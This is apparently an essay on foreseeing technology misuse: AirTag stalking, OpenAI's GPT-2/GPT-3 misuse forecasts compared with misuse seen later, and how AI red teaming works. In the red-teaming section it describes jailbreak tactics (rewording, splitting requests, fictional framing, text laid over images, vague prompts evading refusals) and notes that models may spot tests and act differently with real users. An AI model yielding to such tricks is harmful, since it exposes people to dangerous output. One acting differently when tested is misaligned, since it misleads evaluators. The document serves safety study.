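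The 2026 lawsuits give a much larger figure. Apple reportedly received more than 40,000 stalking reports between April 2021 and April 2024, or about 36 a day. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tags were in use and how many reports were correct. Apple's *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022) notes that people also get alerts for innocent reasons, such as borrowing keys with a tag attached. It calls misuse "rare" but gives no numbers.

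The lawsuits are more useful for showing how the defences failed. *Class Action Complaint*, which began the main case in December 2022, mentions at least two reported murders in which the killer had tracked the victim with an AirTag. Thirty-eight people eventually joined the case. Chhabria's ruling retells several of their accounts, which he had to treat as true at that stage:

- Hollye Humphreys ignored alerts for three days because she had never heard of AirTags. Her ex-husband had allegedly hidden one in the back seat of her car.
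- John Kirkman's daughter saw an alert in his car and didn't mention it, because she did not know what it meant. He later found a tag taped inside the rear bumper.
- Àine O'Neill understood her alert and heard the tag beeping under her car, but neither she nor two garages could find it. Apple told her it could not disable the tag remotely. The alerts continued for over a month, and she gave up her life in Los Angeles and moved back to Ireland.

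In all three accounts, a phone detected the tag, but the victim still could not stop the tracking promptly. The faults were the wording of the message, the volume of the sound, and Apple's assumption that anyone who got an alert could find the tag.

In March 2024, Judge Chhabria let three Californians' claims of negligence and defective design go ahead, though he called it "a close question". In March 2026, he refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class because state laws and the stalking incidents differ. More than 30 people then sued separately. Apple argues that the suits unfairly hold it responsible for other people's deliberate crimes. Neither of Chhabria's rulings decided whether Apple took enough care.

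### Corrections since 2021

Apple first shortened the delay before the sound from three days to between 8 and 24 hours. This helped people whose stalker lived elsewhere, but did much less for those who lived with him. Suppose a woman is away from her partner for ten hours a day. If the delay is equally likely to be any length between 8 and 24 hours, the AirTag will sound before she gets home on only about one day in eight. On the other days she gets home first and the timer starts again. 9to5Mac had doubted in 2021 that a software tweak could fix this problem, because the problem was central to the design.

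In December 2021 Apple released an Android app that could scan for AirTags. People had to download and run it themselves, so it mainly helped those who already suspected they were being tracked.

In February 2022 Apple announced that everyone setting up an AirTag would see a warning that tracking people without their consent is a crime in many places. It also planned earlier alerts, a louder sequence of tones, and a way for owners of newer iPhones to see the distance and direction to a hidden tag. The distance and direction feature might have spared O'Neill the trips to the garages, if her phone supported it.

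Android users still had no automatic alerts. Apple (2023) announced in May that it and Google had drafted a standard that would let iPhones and Android phones detect trackers from any company that adopted it. Samsung, Tile and three other makers expressed support, and Olsen welcomed the effort. Fortune (2023) reported that the companies hoped to have a plan in place by the end of the year. According to Apple's *Archive*, the alerts reached iPhones and Android phones on 13 May 2024, three years after AirTag went on sale.

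Fowler's and Hill's tests are too old to show how well detection works now, particularly since Apple released a new AirTag in January 2026. Much of the recent evidence comes from people who are suing. In their complaints, they describe a delay of four to eight hours before an alert, and tags sold on eBay with the speaker removed. In *Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims*, Sellers (2026) reports on an iPhone user who says she never got an alert about a tag taped under her car. Another suit, covered in AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026), concerns alerts that someone can switch off with the phone's passcode, which a partner may well know.

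These cases show that detection can still fail, but not how often, since someone whose phone finds a tag within an hour has little reason to sue. In a fair test, testers would hide tags, some of them silenced, among the belongings of consenting volunteers with various phones, including some volunteers who live with the tag's owner. The testers would record how long each person took to get an alert, understand it and find the tag.

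### Which stalker Apple pictured

Apple clearly foresaw that people could use AirTags for stalking, and it added safety features before launch. References to these features appeared in test versions of the iPhone's software long before Apple announced the AirTag. Apple did better at both foreseeing the harm and acting on it than Twitter did with the retweet button, and than many rival tracker companies did.

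The two largest gaps differ in whether Apple foresaw them. Apple described the harm specifically enough to design an alarm, but the alarm suited a stranger who plants a tag and stays away, not a husband who comes home every evening. Apple did foresee the gap for people with Android phones, since its launch announcement mentions people without an Apple device and offers them the sound. It released the product anyway, so it had judged that gap acceptable. Apple reportedly wrote in internal documents that the safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use", which suggests that it also knew their limits.

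Apple argued in court that Judge Chhabria should ask whether stalking was foreseeable *despite* the safeguards. Chhabria replied that the legal duty depends on a more general question, whether selling trackers foreseeably leads to stalking. But Apple's question is more useful for judging a company's foresight. Stalking of people who live with their stalker was foreseeable despite the safeguards, because Streett predicted in the month of the launch that the safeguards would fail them.

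A review with survivors' advocates would therefore very probably have found the problem with the timer. The advocates might also have noticed that the message was unclear. Axbom, in a critique of the design, asked whether Apple had worked with women's shelters on the wording. Advocates know that leaving an abuser can be the most dangerous time, so they could have questioned the instructions for disabling a tag. According to the lawsuit, removing the battery notifies the owner, who then knows that his victim has found the tag.

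WIRED's opinion piece *Apple's AirTags Are a Gift to Stalkers* urged Apple to involve abuse survivors and experts in development from the start. The advocates would have needed to work directly with Apple's engineers, as participants in constructive technology assessment do. iDrop News wondered how well NNEDV understood that a tag works only near Apple devices. NNEDV had already consulted for Apple, so secrecy was less of an obstacle than it might seem.

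Such a review could not have forced Apple to wait for Android alerts, which took another year after the draft standard. Reviewers could have argued for having the scanning app ready at launch, since Apple released one eight months later. Advocates could not have said exactly how long the delays before alerts should be. A short delay catches more stalkers but produces more false alarms over borrowed keys, and Apple would have had to measure that tradeoff by testing tags with volunteers.

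## The misuse OpenAI feared from GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the misuse it saw

Outsiders learned some of what Apple had thought about AirTag only from documents quoted in lawsuits. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was more open about its early language models. It described the misuse it feared before releasing the models, and later reported how it saw people use them. Its forecasts are therefore unusually easy to check, although most of the evidence for what happened also comes from OpenAI.

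### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that had learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages. Given the opening of an article, it could carry on for a page or more. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water, and even on familiar topics like Brexit only about half of its attempts were reasonable. The announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists four ways in which people might misuse the technology:

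- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- mass-producing abusive or fake posts for social media
- mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or installing harmful software

OpenAI added that there might be other misuses it could not yet anticipate. It withheld the full GPT-2 model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and released a version less than a tenth of that size. It called this an experiment and was not sure it was the right decision. Other researchers could build their own version, but OpenAI hoped the delay would give people time to discuss what such systems might do.

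The company then released larger versions, pausing after each one to look for misuse. A model with 355 million parameters came out in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

Meanwhile, researchers at four outside institutions studied the larger versions. In a Cornell University study that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist might. In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and that of the 774-million-parameter version at 6.72. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

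Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got it to produce propaganda for each ideology. Groups at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied GPT-2's biases and how well software could detect its text.

These studies were about what people could do with GPT-2. To find out whether anyone wanted to misuse it, OpenAI watched online forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. According to the company's November report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), people had talked about misusing GPT-2 after the announcement, apparently because of the press coverage, but the talk had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues found a few explicit plans, made by people who knew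 little about machine learning, and no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code.

The report concluded that threats from less skilled groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought". It could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who don't discuss their work on public forums. Several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

### Exaggerated fear or cheap caution

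OpenAI named four kinds of misuse and nine months later had found no strong evidence of any of them. The simplest reading is that it exaggerated the danger.

The lack of observed misuse continued after OpenAI released the full GPT-2, so withholding the model doesn't fully explain it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the May 2020 paper that introduced GPT-2's much larger successor, GPT-3, covered about six more months of monitoring. It reported no successful misuse by low- or medium-skilled groups, and professional threat analysts had noticed no change in the operations of state-backed groups. Withholding GPT-2 had also become less effective because others were building similar models. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and students at Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to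 show that it was feasible.

A more charitable view is that OpenAI's caution did little harm and taught people something about misuse. Some researchers had to wait nine months for the largest version of GPT-2, but in the meantime developers used the smaller ones for grammar correction, code completion and games. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that the release process had helped OpenAI understand and anticipate malicious uses.

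People disagreed about the decision from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for release. Its author did not claim to know which side was right, but thought the case for release had received too little careful attention.

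Both readings are largely correct. The fear was exaggerated as a forecast for 2019, and finding that out required only a nine-month delay. It would be more harmful if people took later warnings less seriously as a result, but nobody seems to have measured this.

OpenAI's mistake in 2019 was mostly to underestimate the human labour needed to misuse GPT-2. The model's best articles were convincing, but someone had to throw away the bad ones. Brown and colleagues gave the example of a disinformation bot that writes coherently 99% of the time. A person still has to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. A spammer with a template that already works has little reason to switch to a tool that needs supervision. The Cornell study used hand-picked samples, so it showed how persuasive GPT-2 could be but not how much work it would take to use.

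Solaiman and colleagues expected this obstacle to disappear. They predicted that someone would eventually build a public service for generating large amounts of text, and that easy interfaces could let unskilled people misuse language models. They called this "a substantial threat" but could not say when it would happen. OpenAI itself launched such a service seven months later.

### Reviewing GPT-3's customers

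OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers instead of letting people download it. Customers' software sent text to the servers and received a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this arrangement: it brought in money, spared customers the expense of running a huge model, and let the company cut off anyone who misused it. The last reason is close to Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to correct. OpenAI admitted that it could not predict everything people would do with GPT-3, and it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

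A customer could experiment privately, but had to pass a review before putting an application in front of the public. The reviewers asked:

- whether OpenAI currently supported this kind of use
- how open-ended the application was
- how risky it was
- how the customer planned to deal with misuse
- who the end users were

The question about open-endedness was especially important. A website where anyone can use GPT-3 to generate any amount of text about anything is much easier to misuse than a tool that drafts two-sentence replies for shop staff to check before sending, even if the website's owner is honest. OpenAI suggested ways to make open-ended applications safer, including limits on length and topic, filters, monitoring, and human review of the output.

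This was a sensible release gate for other companies' products. Reviewers asked about end users, which Twitter's team had hardly done for the retweet button. But they relied partly on what customers told them, so someone planning to send spam could describe the application as an advertising assistant. OpenAI therefore also watched how customers used the service, and said it would remove those who used it for harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam or "astroturfing" (faking grassroots support).

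Outside researchers also worried about propaganda. Researchers at Middlebury had needed to train GPT-2 on extremist writing, but they found that GPT-3 could pick up its style and intent from a few tweets, forum posts or emails. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), they warned that the main danger was a dramatic increase in influential text that readers would think a human wrote.

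Brown and colleagues gave a longer list of possible misuses than the one from 2019, adding abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and "pretexting", in which someone invents a story or identity to get information out of a victim. They judged that less skilled groups were not an immediate threat, but that more reliable models could change this.

### What OpenAI met instead

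By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion or politics. It had designed its rules and detection systems for the risks it expected, such as misleading political content and malware written with Codex, its model for writing code. Much of the misuse it found was more mundane, such as spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies.

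OpenAI wrote that it had failed to anticipate some of this misuse, and had anticipated some but not expected it to be so common. It did not say which group its two examples, spam and racist roleplay, belonged to. Spam clearly belongs in the second, since it had been on the list since 2019. OpenAI therefore failed at the third of the four questions, how much weight to give the harm. Racist roleplay probably belongs in the first group, because the closest item on the 2019 list is abusive posts for social media, and someone who acts out a fantasy with a language model may never show the result to anyone.

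*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an earlier report on a discussion among researchers, left open whether to worry more about profit-seekers producing low-grade spam or governments producing persuasive disinformation. OpenAI had concentrated on persuasive disinformation from governments.

OpenAI traced one of its errors to reasoning from past cases. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company assumed long texts were the danger and limited how much GPT-3 could write at once. It then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. By 2022 it thought short posts that drew attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

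OpenAI's tests were also a problem. Academic datasets for measuring harmful output often used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those that real users typed. They also left out some kinds of output that OpenAI had found to accompany misuse, such as erotic text. OpenAI could therefore learn little from a model's good score about what customers would do with it.

### Propaganda and scams in 2025 and 2026

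OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models are the most direct test of its forecasts, though Anthropic and Google also publish such reports. OpenAI's reports contain examples of all four misuses it named in 2019.

The clearest case of misleading articles came in October 2026. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. In this campaign the long texts seem to have spread more widely than the short ones, so OpenAI's original worry about length looks more justified now than it did in 2022.

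OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes scammers who impersonated lawyers and an FBI unit and offered to recover fraud victims' lost money. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, but also to make fake membership cards for a bar association.

Another group, probably in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to young Indonesian men. An AI chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to the messaging app Telegram. There, human scammers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of invented "missions", each more expensive than the last. OpenAI thought the group was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, based mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which the company could not verify.

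OpenAI found mass-produced posts from a Russian network, which generated batches of short comments that accounts on X and Telegram then posted as though they came from different parts of the world. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that produced comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines, and the October edition includes phishing and malware.

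OpenAI has therefore been right about the kinds of misuse, but there is less evidence that AI made the campaigns much more powerful. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were more popular. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate campaign that seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

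A Russian operation in Latin America did better, with some of its claims spreading far enough to prompt official denials. It used a fake research centre, forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first at that level that the company had disrupted. But its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier.

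In their early forecast, Brown and colleagues assumed that many harmful activities were limited by the need for people to write good text. If so, those activities should have grown quickly once models made such text easy to produce. In OpenAI's later cases, getting anyone to read the text was often harder than producing it. Solaiman and colleagues had half expected this in 2019. They noted that online platforms catch abuse largely through signals such as an account's network address, its connections and the timing of its messages, and they were somewhat reassured that better writing alone would not be enough for major misuse.

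Several common uses were on neither the 2019 list nor the 2020 list. Scammers had ChatGPT analyse their accounts, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and write daily reports on how much money each victim might still pay. The lists mostly covered deceptive text, but none of this text needs to deceive anyone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) also describes an apparent surveillance operation. Neither list included surveillance, although a broader 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, to which OpenAI contributed, had discussed it.

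### Scoring the forecasts

The table sorts the main predictions into hits, misses and false alarms. "Early" marks a prediction that was right about the kind of harm, but the harm came later than predicted.

| Misuse | Predicted | What OpenAI later saw | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | 2019 | Nearly 100 articles under false names, 2025–26 | Hit, early |
| Impersonation | 2019 | Fake lawyers and officials, 2026 | Hit, early |
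| Fake social media posts | 2019 | Batches of comments, often with small audiences | Hit, early |
| Spam and phishing | 2019 | Medical spam by 2022, phishing by 2025 | Hit, early, then given too little weight |
| Prompt misuse of GPT-2 itself | 2019 | No successful cases by May 2020 | False alarm |
| Long texts as the main danger | 2020 | Length limits made little difference, but long articles worked in 2026 | False alarm at first, now unclear |
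| Racist roleplay | No | A notable problem by 2022 | Miss |
| Routine office work for scammers | No | Translation, accounts and staff reports, 2026 | Miss |

At least two more misuses on the 2020 list have occurred. Teachers have seen plenty of essays written by chatbots, and the February 2026 report describes operators, probably Chinese, who used ChatGPT to draft emails to US officials from a consultancy that seems to have been a front. It is harder to judge whether the list was right about abuse of legal processes, because it is unclear what Brown and colleagues meant by it.

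Calling the 2019 list "early" is slightly generous, since it gave no dates, but the company's decision to withhold the model and its later remark about immediacy show that it expected trouble fairly soon. In 2020 it may have made the opposite mistake. It called the threat from less skilled groups "not immediate", and within two years it had stopped hundreds of attempts at misuse. Whether it was wrong depends on what "immediate" means. A forecast such as "we expect to remove at least 50 spammers in the first year" would have avoided this ambiguity.

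Some of the correct predictions were also easy to get right because they were broad. "Impersonate others online" covers a fake lawyer, a fake girlfriend and a fake journalist, which require quite different defences. Someone reading that phrase in 2019 would probably not have thought of a fraudster who pretends to rescue people from fraud.

The apparent false alarms may not have been false, because OpenAI sees little of what happens outside its own service. Anyone could run GPT-2 privately after November 2019, and a government that did so would not have discussed it on a forum. Software that detects AI text could not remove this uncertainty either. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2's output. Suppose it is also right about 95% of human writing, and a shop runs it on 100,000 reviews, of which GPT-2 wrote 1,000. It will flag 950 of those but also 4,950 written by people,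 so about five out of every six flagged reviews will be human-written. OpenAI thought a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

Developers may not see misuse that continues outside their products, as a case in the February 2026 report shows. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the group's own computers. If the user had edited them elsewhere, OpenAI might have counted the refusal as having prevented harm.

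Precautions also make it harder to judge whether the fears were false alarms. If OpenAI's reviewers turned away customers who wanted to flood social media with propaganda, that would partly explain the lack of propaganda from GPT-3 in 2022. A count of rejected applications, with reasons, would have helped to show whether this happened, but OpenAI didn't publish one.

The pilot study of long texts shows a better way to find out whether a precaution is needed. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because it expected misuse, then loosened the limit for a small number of customers and looked at what they did. It could test other precautions the same way, as long as it could detect and stop the feared misuse quickly. That would be reasonable for spam, but not for harm that is serious and hard to reverse.

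## What red teaming finds and misses

In 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that learned from the people it talked to. Less than 16 hours later the company had to take it offline. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), the Spanish version of a University of Texas case study, users had got Tay to suggest that Hitler was right and that feminism was a disease.

Microsoft tested Tay before launching it. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, wrote in an apology quoted by Ethics Unwrapped that the company had built filters, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". He blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability.

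The attackers came from the message board 4chan. They could easily make Tay say what they wanted by using its "repeat after me" option. Tay also picked up abusive language and used it unprompted. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, describes a user who innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism".

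A tester told to make Tay say something vile would very probably have found the problem with "repeat after me" within minutes. The learned abuse was harder to find, because a few testers cannot easily imitate a crowd that spends hours teaching a chatbot the same insults. Lee's explanation therefore fits the learned abuse better than the repeated sentences, which one person could produce without coordination. Microsoft had evidently considered abuse in general, since it built filters, but the tests Lee describes were meant to make Tay pleasant to talk to.

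In *red teaming*, people or programs attack or provoke a system to find harmful behaviour, ideally before the public does.

### How an exercise runs

The US military used the term "red team" in the 1960s for people who played the part of the Soviet Union (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and OpenAI has used outside red teamers for major launches since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises an exercise. Suppose the bank with the payment app wants to run a similar exercise on a new AI model that helps customers word their notes.

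For each area in scope, the organisers first ask what could go wrong, for whom, and who or what would cause it. The bank might list a man who wants a threat that the abuse filter won't recognise, and a fraudster who wants to sound like the bank's security department. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the possible harm and working back to the ways someone could cause it. The team at Microsoft found this more useful than starting from a list of known tricks.

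Next, the organisers recruit testers to suit the scope. OpenAI gave priority to testers from fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and to people who knew about misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Other exercises use crowdworkers, or AI models that write the attacks.

The organisers also choose which version to test. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but its faults may be gone by launch. If the organisers wait for the finished product, they can test what customers will see, but there is less time to fix any faults.

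The testers receive written instructions that describe the product, the risks to look for, and how to record results. If the model refuses a request to write a threat, they might reword it, spread it over several messages, or claim to be writing a novel. Simple tricks often work. Microsoft's team tested a model that usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the testers laid the same kind of request over a picture.

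Testers usually record each request and response, the type of harm, and how serious they think it is. The company must then decide whether the response breaks its rules, and sometimes it has no rule for the case. Bullwinkel and colleagues use AI models to judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but rely on human experts for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Even when a response is clearly harmful, the team may not know why the model produced it or how often the same request would produce it again.

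At Microsoft, the product team is responsible for fixing the problems the red team finds. The company put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair, which is sensible because a repair can introduce new risks. OpenAI turns successful attacks into automatic tests. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write variations on the red teamers' requests so that engineers could check many similar cases with little effort.

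### Listed harms and open-ended search

The bank could give its testers a list of harms to check for, or ask them to find anything that worries them. A list makes it easier to compare versions of a product and to see which areas nobody has tested. An open-ended search gives testers a better chance of finding a harm the organisers had not thought of. OpenAI uses both, and often gives open-ended instructions when looking for new risks.

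Red teaming by outsiders can still be limited to problems the organisers chose in advance. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a US exercise that enrolled 457 members of the public in late 2024. Participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make mistakes, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The organisers recruited widely in part because critics say that companies' own teams lack diversity and favour the companies' categories of harm. But if the travel adviser had leaked customers' addresses, that would have fallen outside all three tasks.

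A follow-up exercise drew its testers from the 30 highest scorers. These testers looked for six listed kinds of risk, and the organisers also asked them to judge how useful the list was, which takes little extra work and can reveal what the list leaves out.

Testers given open-ended instructions can still search narrowly. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that testers with limited time sometimes kept attacking the same weakness because doing so reliably produced harmful answers. If the bank pays its testers for each harmful note, it is likely to get many versions of the one that is easiest to produce.

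AI companies promise very little open-ended searching for new risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. None scored above 10% on commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk. The study scored only the documents, and the companies' practices may be better. For example, OpenAI's open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its protections against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm.

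### An experiment on instructions

The wording of a premortem may affect what people look for, and there is better evidence that this happens in red teaming. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attacks. They found thirteen ways in which the instructions varied:

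- **The task:** how specific the area of harm was, how long the instructions were, and whether they included examples or definitions of harm. One exercise simply asked people to make the AI "behave badly", while others named a single field and defined each category of harm.
- **The testers and the target:** how much expertise the testers needed, and what kind of system they attacked.
- **The rules:** what testers were allowed to do, whether they also judged the results, how the organisers evaluated an attack, and what form the reports had to take.
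- **The arrangements:** how much time or computing the testers had, whether they worked simultaneously, and what they got for taking part. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks.

Feffer and colleagues then ran a simulation with an AI model as the attacker. They started with five sets of instructions from real exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest instructions named only "physical harm", the next level named loss of life, and the most detailed added a specific danger, a recipe for the poison ricin.

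This gave 45 versions of the instructions. For each version, the attacking model wrote 100 requests and refined them with the same automatic procedure. Feffer and colleagues sent the requests to five target models, making 22,500 attacks. Another model rated each response from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success. After the researchers excluded faulty responses, 20,812 attacks remained.

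| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% broad, 16.1% intermediate, 17.3% precise |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |

All four properties made a statistically significant difference, but the effect of detail varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm and for harm to autonomy. The most precise instructions worked best only for psychological harm, succeeding 22.7% of the time compared with 20.7% for the broad ones. On GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and precise ones only 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues think naming something like ricin triggers the model's refusals, while a vaguer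 request may get past them.

Changing the area of harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. From a starting success rate of 17%, increases of that size would raise the rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. So the area of harm organisers ask testers to look for can affect the results nearly as much as the choice of model. The main patterns also appeared when Feffer and colleagues used a stronger commercial model as either the attacker or the target.

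The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the table suggests. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the area of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which differed in many other ways, such as the rules they gave. An organiser who adds examples to a different set may therefore not see the same improvement. Instructions of different lengths also differed in other ways, and when the analysis allowed for this, short instructions did better than long ones.

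The attackers were also AI models, following instructions people had written for other people. Feffer and colleagues say a simulation can't replace a study with human testers.

The simulation's main limitation for predicting misuse is that it fixed the harm in advance, so it measured success at provoking known harms, not at discovering new ones. A hundred successes with the same trick counted as a hundred, and an attacker got no extra credit for finding a kind of harm that nobody had named. Instructions that do well on this measure could even hinder discovery. Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples help because the attacker can imitate them, but a tester who imitates examples is less likely to try something new.

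The experiment is still a good reason to distrust a report that gives only a low count of the problems red teamers found. If the bank's instructions cover hate speech but not threats, a low number of threats is partly a result of the instructions. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them under the thirteen headings if publishing them would help attackers.

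### The arithmetic of rare harms

Testers can also miss a harm because it is rare. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The probability that a single conversation is harmless is 0.9999. If the conversations are independent, the probability that all of *n* conversations are harmless is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of seeing the harm at least once is

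1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Test conversations | Chance of seeing the harm at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm at least once, testers need about three times as many conversations as it takes, on average, for the harm to occur once. For a harm that occurs in one conversation in a million, they would need about 3 million. They also have to recognise the harm. If they notice only half of the cases, 30,000 conversations give them a 78% chance, instead of 95%, of catching a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000.

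Even rates this low can affect many people when a product is popular. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If 0.01% of them came to harm in a week, that would be 120,000 people. A test that finds no harm may not rule out such rates. A team that holds 1,000 random conversations and sees no harm can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If 1.2 billion people had one conversation each, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3.6 million harmful conversations.

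Red teamers try to provoke harms rather than hold random conversations, so the table is too pessimistic about the harms they target. If their attacks raise the rate of a harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about 300 attempts are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. The table may be too optimistic about harms that nobody on the team has thought of, because the team's conversations can be quite unlike those of customers.

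Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish attackers, who try to get around safeguards, from ordinary users who set off harmful behaviour by accident. They think the accidental cases are probably worse, and that most safety research neglects them. Their team has therefore played users in distress, such as someone who has lost a loved one or talks about self-harm. This is a good idea, but the testers know the grief is invented and they can stop whenever they like. Recent models also often identify a conversation as a possible test, so they may behave differently with real users.

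*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate rare behaviour without running millions of conversations. The researchers first estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each question in a small test, since a question that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth try. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the risks of the worst questions fall roughly on a straight line as the number of questions grows. The researchers use the ten riskiest questions to fit this line, then extend it to a much larger number of questions.

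Forecasts of misuse risk among 90,000 questions, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 could be forecast as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Such forecasts can still warn a company of a problem that didn't show up in its test. But the method assumes that customers' questions resemble the test questions, which is hard to ensure before anyone has used the product.

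*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that estimates the rate of harmful answers to a given question with 5% of the usual number of samples. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing likely examples of a rare behaviour, so that researchers can study it before release. All of these methods require someone to specify the behaviour first, so they would help the bank find out how often its model writes threats only if the bank already knew to look for them.

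### Criticisms and replies

Feffer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They accepted that companies might be using it well in private, but companies publish so little that outsiders usually can't tell. Of the six exercises they examined, three had led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a full set of attacks, 38,961 of them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues similarly complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that many results appear only as short summaries, so nobody could reproduce them.

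Some of this secrecy is fair because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, publishing a working attack can help people misuse the model. But this risk doesn't justify hiding how many testers took part, how long they had or which areas they covered. A company could also share the attacks with an outside evaluator in confidence.

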